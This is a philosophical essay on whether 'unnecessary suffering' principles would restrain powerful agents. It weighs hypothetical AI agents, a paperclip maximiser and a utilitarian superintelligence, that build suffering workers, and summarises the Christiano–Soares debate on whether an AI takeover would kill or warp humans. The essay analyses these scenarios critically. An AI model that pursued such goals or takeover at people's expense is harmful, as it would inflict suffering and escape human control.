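Something like this happened to chickens. Farmers used to let them outdoors at least part of the time, because chickens kept inside became short of vitamin D. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep chickens inside for their whole lives, and antibiotics let them pack the birds closely together. Farmers used these discoveries to produce cheaper meat, when they could have used them to keep healthier birds in the old conditions.

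In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, West (2017) explains that he once expected the future to be bad because the trend in farming made him think technology would keep making things worse. An acquaintance changed his mind by arguing that people are lazy rather than evil, so they will give up cruelty once an alternative is easier. For example, cars and trucks have replaced horses and mules, and robots that feel nothing could one day replace people forced to harvest cocoa.

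The argument also assumes that people give a small positive weight to avoiding suffering. Some people pay more for meat they believe to be humane, and West knows of no large group that pays more for cruelty. If the price of avoiding suffering keeps falling, it may fall below the small amount that most people are willing to pay.

But the choice depends on how far the gentle method falls short of the best alternative, and cruel methods can improve too. Plan E gave up less output than plan B and caused less suffering, but the agent still rejected it once plan F became available. Meat grown without animals would have to compete with whatever factory farms can do by then.

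Laziness is also reassuring for a reason that West's argument doesn't mention. A lazy person stops once he has enough, so if a machine does his work, he has little reason to look for a crueller one that does slightly more. A maximiser always has a use for another unit of output, so it might prefer plan F even without malice.

### Growing goals and limited concerns

Sotala and Gloor point out that any agent that gives weight to preventing suffering has at least some interest in preventing it on an astronomical scale. How much suffering this interest can prevent depends partly on how the interest grows with the amount of suffering at stake.

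Suppose an agent's concern for suffering is bounded, so that it will never give up more than 50 units of output to prevent suffering, however much there is. If a cruel plan yields 60 more units than a gentle one, the agent will choose the cruel plan whether the plan has a thousand victims or a trillion. Such choices may never arise while the agent's factory is small, but they eventually become routine if its goal is open-ended and the factory keeps growing.

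The agent might instead value each extra unit of output less as output grows. Suppose each tenfold increase in output is worth one point to the agent, so going from 10 to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Suppose also that each unit of output causes 10,000 units of suffering, as in plan A, and that the agent counts each unit of suffering as a loss of one hundred-millionth of a point. The agent will stop expanding at an output of about 4,300, because beyond that each extra unit of output would gain it fewer points than the added suffering would lose.

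If every unit of output mattered equally, the agent might never stop. With a weight of one hundred-thousandth, each unit would carry a suffering penalty of only 0.1, so the agent would expand for as long as it could. Because returns diminish, a small but steady concern for suffering eventually outweighs the value of more output, though in the example this happens only after 43 million units of suffering. Even an unbounded concern isn't always enough to prevent suffering, since the utilitarian superintelligence had one and still sacrificed its workers for 10^14 potential lives a second.

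Diminishing returns also support an optimistic argument about wealth. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that money spent on oneself usually brings less and less benefit, while the benefit of money spent on others falls more slowly. A poor person buys food and shelter first, but someone a million times richer than we are would run out of useful things to buy for herself, so even a weak wish to do good might direct almost all of her spending.

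Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of this. They think that if people deliberately choose how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go to whichever preferences level off most slowly. But those preferences need not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more enormous art installations than a rival has. A wish for as many paperclips as possible doesn't level off at all, so the argument implies that a paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips.

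The evidence from today's rich is also discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5 per cent return would give them $800 billion a year, and they donate about $50 billion, or around 6 per cent of that income. Some may be planning to give more later, and a person with a billion dollars is still poor by the standards of the argument. But if personal spending loses its appeal as quickly as the argument assumes, we would expect them to give more.

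Even an agent that puts no weight on suffering might avoid causing it if someone offered it something in return. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a minority who care about digital minds could improve those minds' lives considerably by bargaining with a majority who don't, provided the improvements take few resources. The minority would need to own something the majority wants, and they expect fewer gains from trade when most parties have goals that more resources would always advance. The minority's willingness to trade also gives others a reason to threaten to cause suffering unless they get what they want.

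### Would a trillionth be enough?

In an online exchange about whether a powerful AI would kill everyone, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares discussed how little an agent could care about its victims and still leave them tolerably well off. Christiano measured kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He thought humans would spend well over a millionth of theirs on whatever weak agents existed. Even a trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough to give existing humans a decent life.

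Sparing humanity does seem to take few resources. A reply in the comments on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humanity almost harmless to it using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, an AI would gain very little by killing people, and even a tiny amount of care for them might matter a great deal.

Christiano thought it might well care that much. Humans are the only intelligent species we have observed, and they evolved some kindness towards the weak without anyone intending it. A mind with many messy preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and a preference that uses only a trillionth of the mind's resources is too small for natural selection or training to remove. Developers also train AI systems to imitate humans and to appear kind. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover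 would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

Soares's main reply was that there are many ways to care about weaker agents, and few of them are good for those agents. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves, or keep them alive while changing them into something it liked better. He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend it on turning them into creatures that understood friendship. So an agent may forgo an act of kindness that requires very few resources because it prefers to use them for something else.

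Christiano answered that ordinary people who saw that their help was unwelcome would try something else, and that this doesn't require a rare or delicate kind of caring. He took one counterargument more seriously. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, but developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. If kindness were a serious handicap in training, enough training would remove it. Soares in turn became somewhat more open to the possibility that an AI would keep humans around and warp them instead of killing them, which isn't clearly an improvement for anyone worried mainly about suffering.

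The exchange was about sparing people who already exist, and Christiano said explicitly that he meant a trivial effort, not large sacrifices. The workers an agent creates for its own purposes are a harder case, because treating them well takes more resources as their number grows, while sparing humanity takes a roughly fixed amount, which is a shrinking share of a growing agent's resources.

A share of resources is also different from a weight. In the factory, a weight slightly above one ten-millionth is enough for the agent to choose plan B. But B reduces output by a thousandth, from 100 to 99.9, so an agent that would give up at most a millionth of its output for kindness wouldn't choose it. If the agent could help only some of its workers, losing the same amount of output per unit of suffering prevented, it would prevent about 1,000 of the million units.

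## Limiting which ends can make suffering necessary

Another approach leaves an agent's weight on suffering unchanged and restricts which of its ends can make suffering necessary. *Unnecessary Pain, Nutrition, and Vegetarianism* (1991) points out that an end can itself be unnecessary, and that any pain caused in pursuing it is then unnecessary too. Under the gentlest-means reading, suffering counts as unnecessary only when the means are unnecessary. If paperclips are an unnecessary end, all the suffering in a paperclip factory is unnecessary, however efficient the factory is.

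Limiting the ends requires just one change to the definition of gratuitous suffering. V(p) now measures only how well a plan serves the permitted ends. Two agents with different goals will then agree on whether a plan's suffering is gratuitous, provided they agree on which ends are permitted.

### Only gains in welfare

The mildest restriction that would make much difference is that suffering can be necessary only for a gain in someone's welfare, meaning how well that individual's life goes for them. The gain can be of any size and go to anyone. For plan A in the factory, the result depends on what the output is:

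| What the output is | Gentlest plan that does as much for welfare | Gratuitous suffering in plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips that nobody will use | D (doing nothing) | 1,000,000 |
| Paperclips, of which people can use 90 units | B | 999,990 |
| Happy lives | A | 0 |

These are the same three figures as before, but they now depend on how much good the output does anyone rather than on which agent is running the factory.

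The restriction excludes the paperclip maximiser completely. Even the 10 units of suffering in plan B are gratuitous if nobody will use the paperclips. A maximiser that accepted the restriction would have to give up any number of useless paperclips to prevent one unit of suffering, which amounts to putting an infinite weight on suffering. An agent that wanted paperclips above all else seems to have little reason to agree to that.

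The utilitarian superintelligence can accept this limit without giving anything up, because welfare is all it wants. It can keep building suffering robots to fill the universe with happy lives sooner. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick observed that maximising total happiness means "continuing to add persons" as long as their happiness outweighs the happiness others lose because of their presence. He meant this as a criticism of utilitarianism, though he admitted that nobody handles questions about numbers of people very well.

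One could narrow the restriction to count only gains for people who will exist anyway. But the utilitarian superintelligence also counts potential people, so it has no more reason to accept the narrower restriction than the maximiser has to accept the original one.

The maximiser might also get round the restriction. On some theories, a life goes well to the extent that its subject's desires are satisfied. If one of these theories is true, and the maximiser is the kind of thing whose life can go well or badly, every paperclip increases its welfare. It would resemble Nozick's utility monster, which gains far more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. Or it could create minds that love paperclips and then make paperclips for their sake. When the maximiser is still planning this, the definition should count the suffering involved as gratuitous, because creating minds that were easier to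 please could produce as much welfare with less suffering. Once the minds exist and only paperclips will satisfy them, there may be no plan that satisfies them with less suffering.

Even for human agents, producing some welfare gain, however small, seems too weak a condition for suffering to count as necessary. *Puppies, Pigs, and People* (Norcross 2004) describes Fred, who can no longer taste chocolate properly after a car accident damaged a gland. Puppies produce the hormone he lacks when they suffer severe, prolonged stress. Fred keeps twenty-six of them in small cages in his basement, mutilates them without anaesthetic and butchers them at twenty-six weeks. Each puppy gives him enough hormone for a week.

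Fred takes no pleasure in their suffering, and he tells the court that he would gladly use a painless method if one existed. He therefore satisfies the gentlest-means reading, and he also satisfies the welfare restriction because enjoying chocolate makes his life better.

### Serious purposes and reasonable alternatives

Hurnik and Lehman's *Unnecessary Suffering* would exclude Fred by asking how serious his purpose is. On their view, whether suffering is necessary depends on the seriousness of the purpose, how avoidable the pain is, and practical matters such as costs and a community's available resources. Fred admits that he would be just as healthy without chocolate, but he says his life would be unacceptably impoverished, so he at least thinks his purpose is serious.

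According to *Human beings and the other animals*, most people believe it is wrong to torment or kill an animal for a trivial reason, but humans have traditionally accepted almost any reason except malicious enjoyment.

If the seriousness of a purpose depends on how much the agent cares about it, the paperclip maximiser's purpose is as serious as a purpose can be. But if it depends on how much the purpose matters to a human community, making more paperclips than anyone can use is not serious at all. The utilitarian superintelligence probably meets the seriousness requirement on either interpretation, because creating trillions of happy lives is a serious purpose if those lives count.

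The avoidability condition has the same weakness. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine discusses the rule that scientists may use animals only if there is no reasonable alternative, and says they should switch once an alternative is good enough. This is stricter than the gentlest-means reading, which lets an agent insist on an alternative that is exactly as good. Most factory owners would consider plan B good enough, since it yields 99.9 instead of 100. But in the essay, whether an alternative is good enough depends on the point of the research, and by that standard 99.9 is not good enough for the maximiser, because the point of its factory is to make as many paperclips as possible.

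Taking costs into account can also make the rule more lenient. It seems right to excuse a vet in a poor village who operates without anaesthetic because nobody there can afford it. A superintelligence might be far richer and still claim it has nothing to spare, because it already has a use for everything it owns.

### Vital needs

Needs look like a better measure of seriousness because people can need things they don't want, as children need vegetables, but appealing to needs may still leave us asking which ends count. The political theorist Brian Barry argued that anyone who needs something needs it for some end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of Mary, who needs a hat, perhaps to avoid sunburn. If all needs are like this, then only the ends matter. An arsonist's need for a match, for example, is no reason to give him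 one.

David Wiggins replied in "Claims of Need" that the word "need" also has a categorical sense, in which the purpose is already part of its meaning. In this sense, people need whatever they must have to avoid harm. When someone says that a baby needs its nappy changed, it would be bizarre to ask what for. McLeod, in *Absolute Biological Needs*, defends a similar conclusion without relying on the meaning of the word. He thinks needs can't depend entirely on the goals that persons set themselves, because plants and animals have needs too.

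If suffering can be necessary only for meeting vital needs, Fred's puppies are protected, and so are most farm animals. *Conflicts of Vital Interest* applies a rule like this to animals. It accepts that carnivores have to kill but argues that humans don't, because we can be healthy without hurting animals. The rule allows research that really saves lives but prohibits painful experiments done out of curiosity.

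The paperclip maximiser has no vital need for paperclips. If switching it off would harm it, it may need electricity and spare parts, but probably not a galaxy's worth. It could try to stretch the idea of a vital need by using the independent scholar Colton's argument that we need what reduces danger as well as what we must have to avoid harm. That makes sense for humans, since someone can need a smoke alarm even if their house never catches fire. But a powerful agent can nearly always make itself slightly safer by acquiring more resources or disarming a possible rival. If it vitally needs every reduction in danger, its needs are about as open-ended as its wish for paperclips.

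At first, the needs restriction also stops the utilitarian superintelligence. Nobody is harmed by never existing, so delaying the creation of happy people leaves no need unmet. But people have needs once they exist. If the superintelligence had already created 10^20 people, and some of them would starve unless a billion miserable workers grew food for them, the workers' suffering might be necessary.

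Limiting the ends to vital needs excludes more alien goals than the previous restrictions do, but it also excludes much of what humans care about. The encyclopedia describes James Griffin's example of a group of scholars choosing between an extension to their library and exercise equipment for their health. The scholars value the extension more, but only the equipment meets a need. If either project would give a worker a sore back, the restriction implies that the soreness is necessary for the equipment but gratuitous for the extension.

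Donald VanDeVeer and Paul Taylor tried to leave room for such projects by ranking interests. In "Interspecific Justice" (1979), VanDeVeer divided interests into basic, serious and peripheral ones. He thought nobody may sacrifice an animal's basic interest for a person's peripheral one, but that a person's serious interest can override it if the person has much greater psychological capacities. But a superintelligence might exceed us in these capacities by at least as much as we exceed animals. Nozick had already wondered whether beings from another galaxy could stand to us as we usually think we stand to animals, and whether they could then justifiably use us as means.

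In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Taylor ruled out pursuits such as hunting for sport that are incompatible with respecting wild creatures. But he let people build a library or an airport on wild land if they did as little wrong as possible and valued the project so much that they would not give it up even after coming to respect nature. He did not treat human capacities as a reason to give humans priority. His conditions protect the scholars' library because scholars value it, and an agent that respected nature but valued paperclips above everything else could make the same case for its factory.

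### Proportionality on a common scale

A proportionality requirement can allow a library to count as an end that makes suffering necessary, without relying on a list of needs. Any valuable end may count, but the gain must be large enough to justify the suffering involved, as Lord Coleridge required of Wiley. This resembles the agent's weight on suffering, except that the weight comes from a common scale of value instead of the agent's choice.

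Nozick imagines that he enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in front of the only place where he can do it, and swinging the bat will smash its skull. Hitting the cow adds nothing to his pleasure. He could touch his toes instead, but that would be less fun. He asks whether the extra pleasure, compared with the best exercise that harms no animal, is worth the cow's life.

He asks the same question about meat. If people can eat as healthily and cheaply without it, as he believes Americans can, all they gain from it is the extra pleasure of meals with meat. He thinks this isn't enough to justify eating animals. He also doubts that any principle would allow killing animals for this extra pleasure but not for the extra pleasure of swinging a bat. But he notices that a reader who can't find such a principle might decide instead that it is all right to swing the bat, since the conflict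 between the two judgements doesn't show which one to change.

Norcross expects nearly everyone to agree that Fred's chocolate cannot justify torturing puppies, and argues that most meat eaters are in Fred's position. One of the differences he considers is that Fred intends the puppies to suffer as a means to his pleasure, whereas the suffering on factory farms is a side effect of producing meat cheaply. Norcross therefore changes the story so that the hormone comes from a chemical reaction that happens only when someone forces drain cleaner down a conscious puppy's throat. The suffering is now a side effect, but Fred's behaviour seems no better. If that is right, a paperclip maximiser can't excuse itself by saying that it never intended its workers to suffer.

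Another difference is that people feel more sympathy for puppies than for pigs. Before the 2002 World Cup, several England footballers protested to the South Korean government about its treatment of dogs and cats raised for food, but not about factory farms in England. Norcross argues that this sympathy can't show that puppies matter more unless it responds to a morally relevant difference between the animals. Similarly, whoever sets a common scale needs an argument beyond what they happen to care about. Our indifference to useless paperclips doesn't prove they are worthless, just as the maximiser's indifference to its workers' suffering doesn't make that suffering less important.

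Most humans would rate useless paperclips close to zero, which rules out the maximiser's goal. The utilitarian superintelligence would readily accept a common scale, since it already weighs its workers' suffering against the happiness of potential people. Each of Fred's puppies gives one man a week of chocolate. If one puppy could give everyone who will ever live a lifetime of better chocolate, a scale that simply adds up pleasures might count the puppy's suffering as proportionate too.

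### Just ends

The law of war applies the same test of necessity to both sides, but Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that morality does not. Soldiers who fight for an unjust cause usually can't justify the harm they do, because victory for such a cause is not a good that could outweigh the harm. An invading army with no right to a town can't excuse shelling it on the grounds that there was no gentler way to capture it. McMahan allows some exceptions, such as when soldiers on the unjust side prevent their enemies from massacring civilians.

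In *The Pretext of "Necessary Suffering"*, Clark excluded ends he considered "merely specious, or immoral in themselves". Excluding immoral ends prevents a Caligula who wants to maximise suffering from calling the suffering he causes necessary. It is less clear that it does the same for the paperclip maximiser, because there is nothing immoral about making paperclips. One could say that making them becomes unjust when it causes so much suffering, but that assumes the suffering isn't justified, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

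McMahan's own account of a just war would protect the workers better. On his view, an army may normally attack only people who have made themselves liable to attack, for example by being responsible for a serious wrong. The factory workers have wronged nobody, so neither the maximiser nor the utilitarian superintelligence could treat them as legitimate targets. However, this protection depends on what the victims have done, so it would be the same whatever the agent's end was. It also has exceptions, because McMahan thinks soldiers may sometimes harm innocent people to prevent a much greater evil, and the utilitarian superintelligence believes that every second of delay is such an evil.

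### Who writes the list?

All these restrictions require someone to say which ends count, or how much. The challenge is to do this without losing the wide agreement that made the principle attractive.

If the list contained only human ends, such as health, friendship and knowledge, even humans would find it hard to agree on the details. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, reports that even relativists accept that everyone needs to avoid serious harm, but they object to saying more exactly what that involves. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of Bedouin who say they need camels and swords and young New Yorkers who say they need good internet access. It also notes that refrigerators and central heating used to be things people merely wanted. These disagreements might be manageable, since people have similar bodies and live similar lives. But an agent with alien goals would be agreeing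 to a list that leaves out everything it cares about. The principle would no longer be thin, because accepting it would mean accepting human values.

The list could contain whatever is objectively valuable, whether or not humans care about it. An alien would then have no grounds to call the list biased, but the parties would have to agree on what is valuable. Even the seemingly modest restriction to welfare raises this problem. Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thinks we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not merely feel as if we did. If he is right, a good life involves more than good experiences. A hedonist would deny this, so the two would disagree about what counts as a gain in welfare. Someone who believes that knowledge or wild nature matters for its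 own sake may also object to counting only welfare.

A defender of the list could reply that the parties don't need to agree on everything that has value. An art lover can believe that a great painting has value apart from anyone's enjoyment and still agree that no painting justifies torture. This does make agreement among humans easier. But the maximiser would have to agree that its only final end can never justify any suffering, and it might be easier to persuade such an agent to want something else.

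A purely formal test would avoid the need for a list of acceptable ends. Many philosophers think that moral judgements must be universalisable, meaning that whoever judges an action right in one case must judge it right in every relevantly similar case. Dowling (1990), in *Universalizability, Needs, and Moral Judgements*, argues that this requirement is not enough, because people can apply "moral abominations" consistently, and two people can both satisfy it while contradicting each other. The paperclip maximiser can also satisfy it. It can sincerely say that anyone who can make more paperclips by causing suffering should do so, and it would want others to act on this even if the suffering were its own.

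Formal tests can still stop some cheating. One could forbid agents to include the means in the description of their ends, so that nobody could claim the end of running a factory exactly as they already run it. That would deal with Clark's careless farmer, but an agent that simply wants paperclips would pass the test, because its end doesn't include any means.

Dowling tries to repair the formal test with an uncontroversial addition. He claims that all persons share certain needs because they must have certain capacities and drives to function and flourish. If someone judges that a person ought to do something because of one of these needs, any rational person must judge the same of everyone to whom that reason applies. He hopes this rule doesn't presuppose any moral theory, but he derives the needs from human nature. If a paperclip maximiser can flourish at all, it presumably does so by making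 paperclips, so the factory would be acceptable under a version of his rule written for that kind of mind.

### Unnecessary whatever the agent thinks

A moral realist may dismiss these difficulties because they concern what agents will agree on. The realist can say that facts about which ends justify suffering don't depend on opinion, just as a plant needs water whether or not anyone thinks so. If useless paperclips have no value, then the suffering in the factory is unnecessary even if its owner believes otherwise. Mr Justice Hawkins did not let Wiley's opinion settle whether the suffering of his oxen was necessary, and there seems to be no reason to give a machine's opinion more weight.

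The argument about alien goals began with an agent that accepts the principle and always acts on it. The realist can say there is no such agent. If the paperclip maximiser means what we mean by "unnecessary", it is badly mistaken about what the principle requires. If it means only that the suffering doesn't help to make paperclips, it has accepted a different principle in the same words, much as the Babyeaters' word for "good" is not really a translation of ours.

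This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that the suffering in the factory is acceptable because the maximiser finds it necessary, and the workers could truthfully make it in their own defence. But they suffer just as much whether the maximiser misunderstands the principle or understands it and rejects it.

It matters both whether necessity has a standard independent of the agent's goals and whether the agent will apply that standard. An independent standard is not very hard to find. Someone who rejects realism about value can still define necessity by what living things need to avoid harm, or by rules that a court lays down. The SIrUS criteria for weapons were also independent of anyone's war aims, but governments declined to use them.

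McMahan's work on war shows that the two questions can have very different answers. He believes there is usually a fact about whether a cause is just, and that this fact determines what soldiers may morally do. But nearly every army believes its own cause is just, so if the law gave privileges only to soldiers with a just cause, both sides would claim them. Partly for this reason, he thinks the law should keep treating both sides alike, at least until some impartial body can decide which side has a just cause.

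Wiley faced a court that could impose its own standard on him, but a superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to judge in this way. Even if it discovered the correct standard, a wish for paperclips would give it no motive to follow that standard.

If classical utilitarianism is true and Bostrom's estimate of the number of potential lives is roughly right, the misery of the utilitarian superintelligence's robot workers is necessary by a standard that doesn't depend on what the superintelligence wants. An agent that knew the correct standard and applied it without error would then build these suffering robots.

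## Requiring that suffering benefit the sufferer or have consent

The robot workers gain nothing from the happy lives they make possible. Most of the restrictions on ends allow this because they concern what good the suffering does, not who receives it. Philosophers of religion have long considered the question of who benefits, since many of them want to know how a perfectly good God could let one person suffer for the sake of another. They have also defined gratuitous suffering more carefully than anyone else.

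### Rowe's fawn

In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe imagined a fawn trapped in a forest fire started by lightning. It is horribly burned and lies in agony for days before it dies. Rowe counted such suffering as gratuitous if an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented it without losing some greater good or allowing something equally bad or worse.

Rowe used the case of the fawn to argue that God does not exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* divides his argument into a theological premise, that a perfectly good God would prevent all gratuitous suffering, and a factual premise, that some suffering is gratuitous. In *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, Rowe (2006) points out that people don't credit fawns with free will, so it is hard to explain the fawn's agony as a necessary consequence of its freedom.

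Like the definition used for the factory, Rowe's definition compares alternatives, but it judges them by how good they are rather than by how well they serve the agent's ends. It also treats anything an all-powerful being could do as an available plan, so very little suffering counts as necessary. For example, a surgeon in 1800 could not avoid causing pain because there was no anaesthetic, but God could have cured the patient without surgery.

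### Goods that nobody can see

Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, denied that our failure to see any point in the fawn's suffering gives us good reason to think it has none. His test, CORNEA, allows us to conclude that something isn't there only if we would probably have noticed it if it were. *Wykstra against Rowe bullet points* (2012) uses the example of someone who looks at a hypodermic needle, sees no germs and concludes that there are none. Wykstra thought that God's purposes are about as far beyond us as a parent's are beyond a month-old baby. McBrayer explains in *Evidential Arguments from Evil and the "Seeability" of Compensating Goods* that Wykstra used the test to show that Rowe's factual premise is unjustified.

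This kind of reply is called sceptical theism. Michael Bergmann's version relies only on our ignorance about value. Roughly, we have no good reason to think that the goods we know about are a fair sample of all the goods there are.

If unknown goods might justify the fawn's agony, we can't show that any amount of suffering is gratuitous. Similarly, the factory workers can't tell whether the agent is following plan A or the needlessly cruel plan C unless they know what other plans it has and how well each would serve its ends. A superintelligence accused of pointless cruelty could always reply, perhaps correctly, that its accusers aren't intelligent enough to see the purpose.

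Almeida and Oppy object in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil* that doubts this strong would also undermine ordinary moral reasoning. Someone about to pull a child out of a pond would have to wonder whether the child's drowning would serve a good the rescuer couldn't imagine.

The parallel between God and an alien agent fails because the sceptical theist is defending a God who is good by definition, so any hidden purposes God has are good. A baby can't understand why a doctor is hurting it, but it has a parent who loves it. We have no grounds to assume that an agent whose ends we don't know has good purposes or cares about those it hurts.

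Wes Morriston illustrates the difference in *The Evidential Argument from Goodness* by imagining people who believe in an all-powerful demon that wants as much evil as possible. All the health and pleasure in the world seems to count against their belief, but they can reply that evil often depends on good things, so the demon has to permit some good. Hidden purposes can therefore explain the good a demon permits as easily as the evil God permits. In the alien's case, our ignorance may prevent us from proving that suffering is gratuitous relative to the alien's ends, but it gives us no reason to think that those ends justify the suffering.

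### The good must go to the one who suffers

Several philosophers think a good God couldn't let one person suffer merely to benefit others. Eleonore Stump wrote in 1985 that a good God would allow an evil only if it produced a benefit for the sufferer that God could not have produced without it. Marilyn McCord Adams argued in *Duns Scotus on the Goodness of God* (1987) that the usual defences of God show at best that he is good as a "producer of global goods", and neglect his goodness to the individual creatures who suffer.

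Jeff Jordan named this kind of view "theodical individualism" (a theodicy is an attempt to explain why God allows evil). Maitzen (2009), in *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism*, defines it as the claim that God necessarily permits undeserved, involuntary human suffering only if it "ultimately produces a net benefit for the sufferer". He excludes deserved suffering to satisfy people who believe in retribution, and voluntary suffering because he sees nothing wrong with letting someone donate bone marrow to a stranger.

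Maitzen bases the condition on Kant's claim that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. In his example, God lets Jack die in unbearable pain because only this will get Jill, who has always ignored him, to send him a get-well card of her own free will. Jack likes the card but doesn't think it was remotely worth the pain. Maitzen thinks God has treated Jack unfairly, even if news of his illness also brings the hospital generous donations.

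Plugaru says in *Theodical Individualism* that sceptical theists who accept this condition can no longer suggest that a person's agony might do some good centuries later or in another part of the world. They can still suggest an unknown benefit to the sufferer, perhaps in an afterlife.

Stump's own version is stricter. According to Draper's review of Stump's 2010 book on suffering, *Wandering in Darkness*, she thinks that if someone has not consented in any way, only preventing a greater harm to that person can justify their suffering. A surgeon could therefore cut open an unconscious stranger to stop him bleeding to death, but not to improve his eyesight. Vitale (2012), in *Horrendous Evils and the Ethical Perfection of God*, also distinguishes preventing harm from conferring a "pure benefit", and concludes that pure benefits are the wrong kind of reason for causing or permitting horrors.

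Anyone can accept the idea behind these views without believing in God. The sufferer-centred condition requires that suffering be justified to the one who suffers, either because they benefit from it or consent to it. It supplements the gentlest-means test, since a volunteer can still suffer needlessly if a painless method would have worked as well.

Maitzen's wording of the condition covers only humans, and Stump's explanation of suffering is limited to adults with full mental function, so neither covers the fawn. Mawson (2011), in *Theodical Individualism*, drops the word "human" to include any Martians who are relevantly like us, but he does not settle whether dogs are included. To protect oxen and simple robot workers, the condition has to cover anyone who can suffer.

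### What the condition rules out

With that wider scope, the condition forbids most of the suffering that agents in the earlier examples found useful. Fred's puppies don't benefit from his chocolate, the Babyeaters' children object to being eaten, and the simulated people die when the experiment ends. The condition also forbids the million units of suffering in plan A unless the workers themselves benefit or agree, and this holds whether the factory makes paperclips or happy lives, so nobody has to decide which ends are worthwhile.

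This requirement is also the first restriction that clearly stops the utilitarian superintelligence. The 10^14 potential lives a second would belong to other people, so they can't justify the misery of a worker who gains nothing from them.

The condition still allows ordinary work. Someone who gets a sore back from a job she took for the wages has agreed to the work and benefited from it, provided she understood the job and could have refused.

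Maitzen argues that if God permits only suffering that benefits the sufferer, then stopping it seems as misguided as stopping a vaccination. The worse the suffering, the surer we can be that God would have prevented it unless it benefited the sufferer, and so the less reason we have to step in. Maitzen takes this as an argument against God's existence, since we clearly ought to stop a father from setting fire to his six-year-old son. People who trusted a superintelligence to follow this rule would make the same mistake if they treated the screams from its factory as a good sign.

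### Surgery, quarantine and rescue

Surgery usually meets this requirement easily, because the patient consents and expects to benefit. A child may refuse a painful vaccination, but the vaccination still meets the requirement if it protects the child from something worse. Plugaru's example of a failure is a treatment that puts an unwilling patient through long and extreme pain to extend her life by two seconds.

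Quarantine is a harder case. A healthy-looking traveller who has to spend three lonely weeks in a hospital room suffers so that other people won't catch her disease. She may not agree to it, and she may gain nothing from it.

Mawson's main example is a platoon crossing dangerous ground. The men will be safest overall if one of them walks well ahead, where he will draw enemy fire and find any mines. Nobody volunteers, so the commander picks a man by lot and orders him forward. Mawson thinks the commander should give the order even if he knew that the man would be badly wounded and get nothing in return, and even if the soldiers are conscripts. The sufferer-centred condition seems to forbid the order, even though the platoon as a whole would be in greater danger without it.

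One could reply that the lottery benefits every soldier at the time of the draw. Suppose twenty men each have a one-in-five chance of being wounded if they all advance together. The lottery reduces each man's chance to at most one in twenty. The traveller may likewise have had good reason to favour quarantine laws before she knew she would be the one infected. If a fair chance of benefiting is enough, the condition no longer forbids these cases.

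But a superintelligence could use lotteries too. It could create 10^20 people and choose a billion of them at random for lifelong misery. Each person's risk would be one in a hundred billion, so even a small improvement in everyone else's life might make the gamble worthwhile. The lottery might justify the misery of the people chosen, since they could have been lucky, but it wouldn't justify making robots built to be workers miserable, because they never had that chance.

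Maitzen defends his principle differently. According to Mawson, he says that we resort to quarantine only because our medicine is limited, and that a God without limits has no such excuse. This may be a good defence of a claim about God, but it doesn't help with a superintelligence, which has limits and can truthfully say that it has no painless way to reach the stars as quickly.

Mawson thinks the clearest exceptions are cases where the suffering is small compared with the benefit to a larger group and nothing else could have achieved that benefit. The utilitarian superintelligence meets both requirements by its own estimate. An exception broad enough to cover the platoon could easily permit the robots' suffering again.

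### Beings that would not exist without their suffering

Parents can be almost certain that their child will sometimes suffer without deserving it or gaining from it. Mawson's example is bullying. Few people conclude that having children is wrong, so it seems permissible to create someone whose life will be good overall even if it contains some pointless suffering.

Vitale develops this thought into a defence of God, building on a suggestion that Robert Adams took from Leibniz. Nearly all the evils of history were necessary for the particular people alive today to exist. If a war had never happened, for example, many couples would not have met and their grandchildren would not have been born. Perhaps God allowed such evils because he wanted to create and love these individuals. They can't say they would have been better off without those evils, because they would not have existed.

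An agent could say the same about its workers. Suppose that in plan A, 10,000 robots each suffer 100 units, a million in total, but also enjoy 150 units of happiness. The agent could argue that these robots have lives worth living and that it has made none of them worse off, because a robot that felt no pain would have been a different robot.

But a robot's pain comes after the robot exists, unlike the war, which came before the grandchildren. If the agent can switch off the pain and keep the same robot, the robot would be better off without the pain, and the excuse fails. The excuse is stronger if pain is so central to how the robot thinks that removing it would in effect replace the robot.

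To forbid that design, we would have to compare different possible robots and require the agent to make the happier one. The sufferer-centred condition doesn't imply this rule, because no particular robot benefits from it. We would also have to decide whether the agent must make the happier robot even if it is a slightly worse worker, which is the same problem as in the factory case.

Vitale allows that a creator who wrongs nobody might still have a flawed character, for example by not being loving. This is a serious criticism of a God who is supposed to be perfect, but it probably wouldn't matter to an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips.

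### Torture repaid with bliss

Creating miserable robots can't be excused in this way, because their lives are bad overall. But the utilitarian superintelligence could still build workers that suffer if it gave each of them a retirement long and happy enough to make their life good on balance. Their happiness would count towards its goal like anyone else's.

Maitzen would answer that this compensates for the suffering but doesn't justify it. If I hurt you and then pay you, the money may make up for the harm, but it doesn't show that I was right to hurt you. Stump's wording already excludes such cases, since it requires a benefit that could not have been produced without the suffering, and the retirement could have been just as happy without the misery before it.

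Jerome Gellman suggested that God might bring each person to the highest level of good he can give them, whether or not they undergo a particular episode of suffering. Maitzen (2010) replied in *On Gellman's Attempted Rescue* that if the person will reach that level anyway, it's hard to see how reaching it could justify the suffering.

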